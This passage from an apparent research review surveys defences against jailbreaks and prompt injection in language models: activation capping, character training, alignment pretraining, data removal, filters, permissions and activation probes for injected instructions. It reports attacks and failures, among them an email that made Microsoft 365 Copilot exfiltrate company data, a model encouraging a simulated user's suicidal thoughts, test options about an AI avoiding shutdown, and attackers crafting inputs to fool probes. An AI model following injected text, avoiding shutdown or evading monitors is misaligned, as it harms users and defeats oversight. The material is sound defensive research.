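A refusal mechanism partly separate from the Assistant character would explain several of the results above. Role-play could weaken refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Editing one direction in the activations could restore refusals of both harmless and harmful requests, and a meaningless string could suppress refusal without being evidence for any particular character. Researchers could test this by suppressing the refusal direction while a model continues a dangerous document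 outside a chat. If the model then stops changing the subject but keeps the Assistant's other preferences, such as its preferred result in the coin toss, refusal was working separately from the character.

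## Defences the account suggests and how well they work

If a model's answer depends on which character it is writing, a developer can try to stop the prompt from changing the character, make good characters more common in the training text, or withhold knowledge that a bad character would need. Other defences leave the model unchanged and check its input and output text, or monitor its activations for signs of an attack.

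### Holding the Assistant in place

Each persona vector represents one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows how far the model is from being the Assistant. They told three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, and collected 1,200 answers per role to the same set of questions. After discarding answers that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were towards one end of this direction, and reviewers and consultants were towards the other. The default Assistant was close to the extreme on the consultants' side.

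They then defined the *Assistant Axis* more simply as

v = h̄_Assistant − h̄_roles

which is the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average over the roles. Moving the activations along this axis changes who seems to be speaking. When Qwen 3 32B had instructions to act as an economist and the researchers asked where it came from, it named Alibaba, its developer. After a push away from the Assistant, it named São Paulo as its birthplace. Base models have no trained Assistant, but adding v to their activations made narrators more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. This supports the persona selection model's claim that post-training builds the Assistant from characters the network already knows.

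Conversations can move a model along the axis without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code and writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

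The drift doesn't look much like accumulating evidence. A message's content predicted the position of the model's next reply with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the previous reply with an R² of only about 0.10. If each message added to the odds, its content should predict the change better than the position. The comparison isn't clean, because users' messages also depend on what came before. Ordinary requests can bring the Assistant back. Qwen began one conversation as a broker of inside information and answered several unethical questions, but after some routine requests for explanations, it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

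To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies towards the Assistant, and τ is the lowest value allowed for ⟨h, v⟩. If τ is 5 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5, but if ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, h stays the same. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's own average and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

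Capping cut harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so about 26% to 35% would still succeed after a 60% cut. The researchers also chose the layers and the value of τ by comparing results on these same tests, which probably makes the method look better than it is. No attacker tried to get around the cap.

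A cap may have a drawback that the four tests missed. Requests to write in a particular author's voice also moved models away from the Assistant, so a cap could make them even worse at playing villains. Distance from the Assistant isn't harmful in itself. Angels and demons are about equally far from it, but a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers.

### Training a character to withstand hostile prompts

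In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to make a chosen character the model's default, rather than correcting the model while it writes, as capping does. The same method made models stand by a historical figure's false beliefs in the role-play experiments. The developer writes about ten statements in the character's voice. A larger model answers prompts while following these statements, and the target model is trained to favour those answers over its own. The target model then writes 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and is trained on those too.

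Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters into three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. These characters were more resistant to prompts designed to break role-play than characters created by a system prompt or by steering the activations, and the models lost little or no general ability. However, the test measured whether characters kept their manner, such as sarcasm, and a character can do that while helping with a harmful request. One of the 11 was a saboteur who hides malice in helpful advice, so the method can make a bad character robust too. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suited to a malicious character almost never worked on the original models, but were far more likely to work after the models were trained in that character.

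*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) offers evidence more relevant to jailbreaks. It trained models on abstract positive traits without mentioning any harms, and reports that they resisted a variety of attacks about as well as models given latent adversarial training. That method disturbs a model's activations during training to imitate attacks, and it needs more than 150,000 examples, about a thousand times as many as training on traits.

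A character that reads the hostile prompt can still fall for it, so *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second, honest character that reviews the first one's answers. In 30 attacks aimed only at the main model, the reviewer never approved a harmful answer, though with so few attempts the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. When an automated attacker targeted the reviewer, it succeeded after an average of four attempts. In Qwen3-32B, adding one sentence to the review noting that a jailbreak was under way protected the reviewer through 50 attempts. On the simulator account, that sentence counters the attacker's false evidence with true evidence.

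### Putting better AIs in the training text

Pre-training text contains many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. If the Assistant's character comes partly from such text, changing the text should change the Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary text, and another used text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more used ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

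The researchers then described situations to each model and asked what an AI assistant would do. Each question had one good option and one bad option, such as avoiding shutdown, that would serve many possible goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not the other. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
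|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it also worked in situations the documents didn't cover. After all four models received the same post-training, the one trained with good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time when a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Developers also don't have to restart training, because adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well. Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

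After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose the bad option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. This result doesn't fit a simple account based on the stock of characters. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly.

The main experiments don't include hostile prompts, and resistance to those may improve much less. Suppose that the rate of bad choices is the weight of an ill-behaved component, as in Behavior Expectation Bounds. The fall from 45% to 9% then divides its odds by about 8. At β = 5, the lowest value Wolf and colleagues suggest for Llama models, an attacker could make up for this with

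ln 8.3 / 5 ≈ 0.4

of a sentence. This is a crude estimate, because choosing between two options isn't the same as being a consistent character. But it shows how a large improvement in default behaviour could give little protection from an attacker. Tice and colleagues also found that the good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment when they later trained the models on narrowly harmful data.

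### Taking out what an attacker would need

Developers who publish a model's weights have a particular reason to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, because users can strip out other safeguards and the developer can't recall it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming.

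Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The released model therefore failed twice as many tasks, but it still did far better than the previous model, K3, which solved 33.3%. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model is the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks.

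The timing of the cuts may explain part of this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the model's hacking skill to security material in the later part of base training and in reinforcement learning, and removed that material from both. But K3.1 Pro builds on the same base as K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned earlier.

Even complete removal might not have worked, because a model can infer much of what attackers know. Programmers fixing a bug and attackers exploiting it both have to work out what the program will do with an unexpected input. A network that has learned how programs behave can therefore find weaknesses without having read about an attack. On the simulator account, it can combine the skills of programmers with the motives of fictional villains, both learned from its training text.

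Unwanted material is also hard to remove completely from training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an early language model that could use some basic French even though its training text seemed to contain none. It also notes that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents. Barez and colleagues point out that a model with internet access can look up what its training left out.

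Removal works better for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats left models without that knowledge, and that later tampering didn't easily restore it. Filtering didn't give the same lasting protection against toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. The paper's explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or compliant doesn't require precise knowledge.

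Filters also remove useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the target material but removed more than 8% of the training data. Only 44% of what it flagged was harmful.

### Filters and permissions outside the model

An input filter can look for an attack before the model reads it, and an output filter can stop a harmful answer before anyone sees it. Neither depends on which character the model is writing. An output filter can also reject every answer, whereas a system that draws several answers and keeps the best must return one even if all of them are harmful.

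Kale and Vishwanath tested a simple input filter for prompt injections that used only word frequencies in the text an agent had just read. In applications it had not trained on, the filter would have flagged 87% of the attacks that fooled the agent when they set its threshold using normal text from the new application, but only 38% when they kept the threshold from the training applications. Even at 87%, an attacker who sent ten such attacks would get at least one past the filter about 75% of the time, if the filter caught each one independently.

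Developers can also limit what an agent can do. Kale and Vishwanath mention a case in which a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's internal data to an attacker, without the user clicking anything. If the system had been unable to send data outside the company, the attack would have failed, however the model interpreted the email. This protection fails if developers leave a route unblocked. It also makes the assistant less useful, because one that can't send anything outside the company can't reply to customers. Developers can reduce this problem by asking the user to approve risky actions, though users may approve them without looking.

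### Ignoring an attack or treating it as information

An input filter that deletes suspicious text also deletes any information in it, and training a model to resist injections can make the model ignore that information too. Hermon and colleagues used their planted questions to measure this trade-off between resisting injections and keeping information. In the Stanford example, the user had asked for a list of the universities in the document that contained the planted question. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B with added defences. *SecAlign* trains the model to prefer answers that follow the user's instructions over answers that follow the planted ones, while *DefensiveTokens* adds a few optimised tokens to the input.

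| Defence | Obeyed the planted text | Ignored it | Used it as information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 8% | 50% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 26% | 67% |
| DefensiveTokens | 2% | 54% | 38% |

(The rows don't add up to 100%, because a model can both obey the text and use it, and some answers fit no category.) SecAlign made the model use the planted text correctly more often, while DefensiveTokens mostly made the model ignore it. A test that counted only obedience would miss this difference and rate the two defences about equally.

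More capable models show the same pattern when they act as agents. In 252 scenarios in which the planted text arrived through a tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never carried out the attacker's action. However, they ignored the text in 27% to 47% of cases. The attacks were fixed in advance, so a perfect score doesn't show that these models could withstand an attacker who adapts.

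The right balance depends on the application. Let α be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of obeying an attack, and C_fid the cost of dropping a harmless passage. Dropping the passage is better when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

For a translator, losing a sentence might be ten times as bad as obeying a planted one, so it should drop a passage only if α is above 91%. For an agent that makes payments, obeying a planted sentence might be 1,000 times as bad as losing a real one, so the threshold falls to 0.1%.

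The formula assumes that the system can only process a passage or drop it. A model that reliably treated the passage as somebody else's words wouldn't face this choice, and training can bring models closer to that. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to prefer using planted text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. They left all editing tasks out of the training and tested the model on them. Correct use of the planted text rose from 43% to 81%, and obedience stayed below about 1%. On the simulator account, this is the right kind of defence, because the model still treats the text as evidence about the document but not about what its user wants.

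### Monitoring the activations

If a model's activations show that it has just read an injection, a probe could detect the injection even when the model's answer looks normal. Such probes need little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations, and they score extremely well in standard tests. Kale and Vishwanath showed why those scores can be misleading. They built a classifier that had no access to the model and used only seven numbers, such as how far the conversation had progressed and how long the latest tool output was. In applications it had trained on, it separated attacks from other moments with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

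The standard tests compared moments when an agent had just read an attack with other moments in the same conversations. Attacks arrived at predictable points and made the text longer, so a detector could use timing and length to identify them. Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without one. The seven-number classifier's score fell to between 0.65 and 0.75, and the probes' median score fell to 0.87. The probes had learned something about injections, but much less than their original scores suggested.

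Adding these matched moments to the training data, along with harmless notices formatted like attacks, fixed much of the problem. The table gives medians for six open models.

| Measure | Standard probe | Probe with matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless matched moments flagged, familiar applications | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notices flagged, familiar applications | 98% | 11% |
| Successful attacks caught, familiar applications | 79% | 95% |
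| Successful attacks caught, new applications | 80% | 82% |
| Attacks in plain text flagged, new applications | 95% | 58% |

The researchers also changed the type of classifier, which accounts for most of the improvement in catching successful attacks in familiar applications. The new data mainly reduced false alarms, which matter because a slower system has to check every alarm. If 1% of tool outputs contain an attack and each check takes a second, checking the standard probe's alarms at its default threshold would take about 88 hours per million outputs, compared with 21 for the new probe.

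The last row of the table shows that the new probe is worse at spotting undisguised attacks in unfamiliar applications. It did better than the word-frequency filter when both kept their old thresholds, but when both had thresholds set on the new application's normal text, the filter caught 87% of successful attacks and the probe caught 74%. Access to a model's internal state is therefore not always an advantage. Kale and Vishwanath also didn't test attackers who search for inputs that make the activations look harmless, though other researchers have shown that such inputs can be found.

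Other monitors need the same kind of comparison. Lu and colleagues suggest using a model's position on the Assistant Axis as a warning sign, but harmless conversations about grief or poetry might also trigger it. Propositional probes can accurately report what a text says without revealing that an attacker wrote it.

### Which defences need the account to be true

External filters and permissions would work just as well if the simulator account were false, since they don't depend on how the model produces its text. Removing dangerous facts relies only on a network being unable to state what it can't learn or infer. A probe for injections needs the model's activations to differ after an attack, whether or not the model is simulating anyone.

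Pushing models towards the Assistant along the Assistant Axis raised refusals only slightly. More often, the model still answered but gave harmless advice, such as suggesting a boycott when asked to play a violent environmental extremist. That looks more like a change of character than a stronger refusal mechanism, which makes it less likely that activation capping works only because the axis happens to control harmful answers.

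The account matters most for defences that rely on training in one area to improve behaviour in another. Tice and colleagues' documents could have taught their models to pick the nicer of two options without involving a character. It is harder to explain why training on positive traits, without any harmful requests, would make a model resist jailbreaks unless the network connects those traits to how a person who has them would respond. Even if that connection is real, it may not protect against meaningless strings that suppress refusal without changing the character. Lu and colleagues tested capping only against jailbreaks that worked through a persona, so we don't know whether it would stop such a string.
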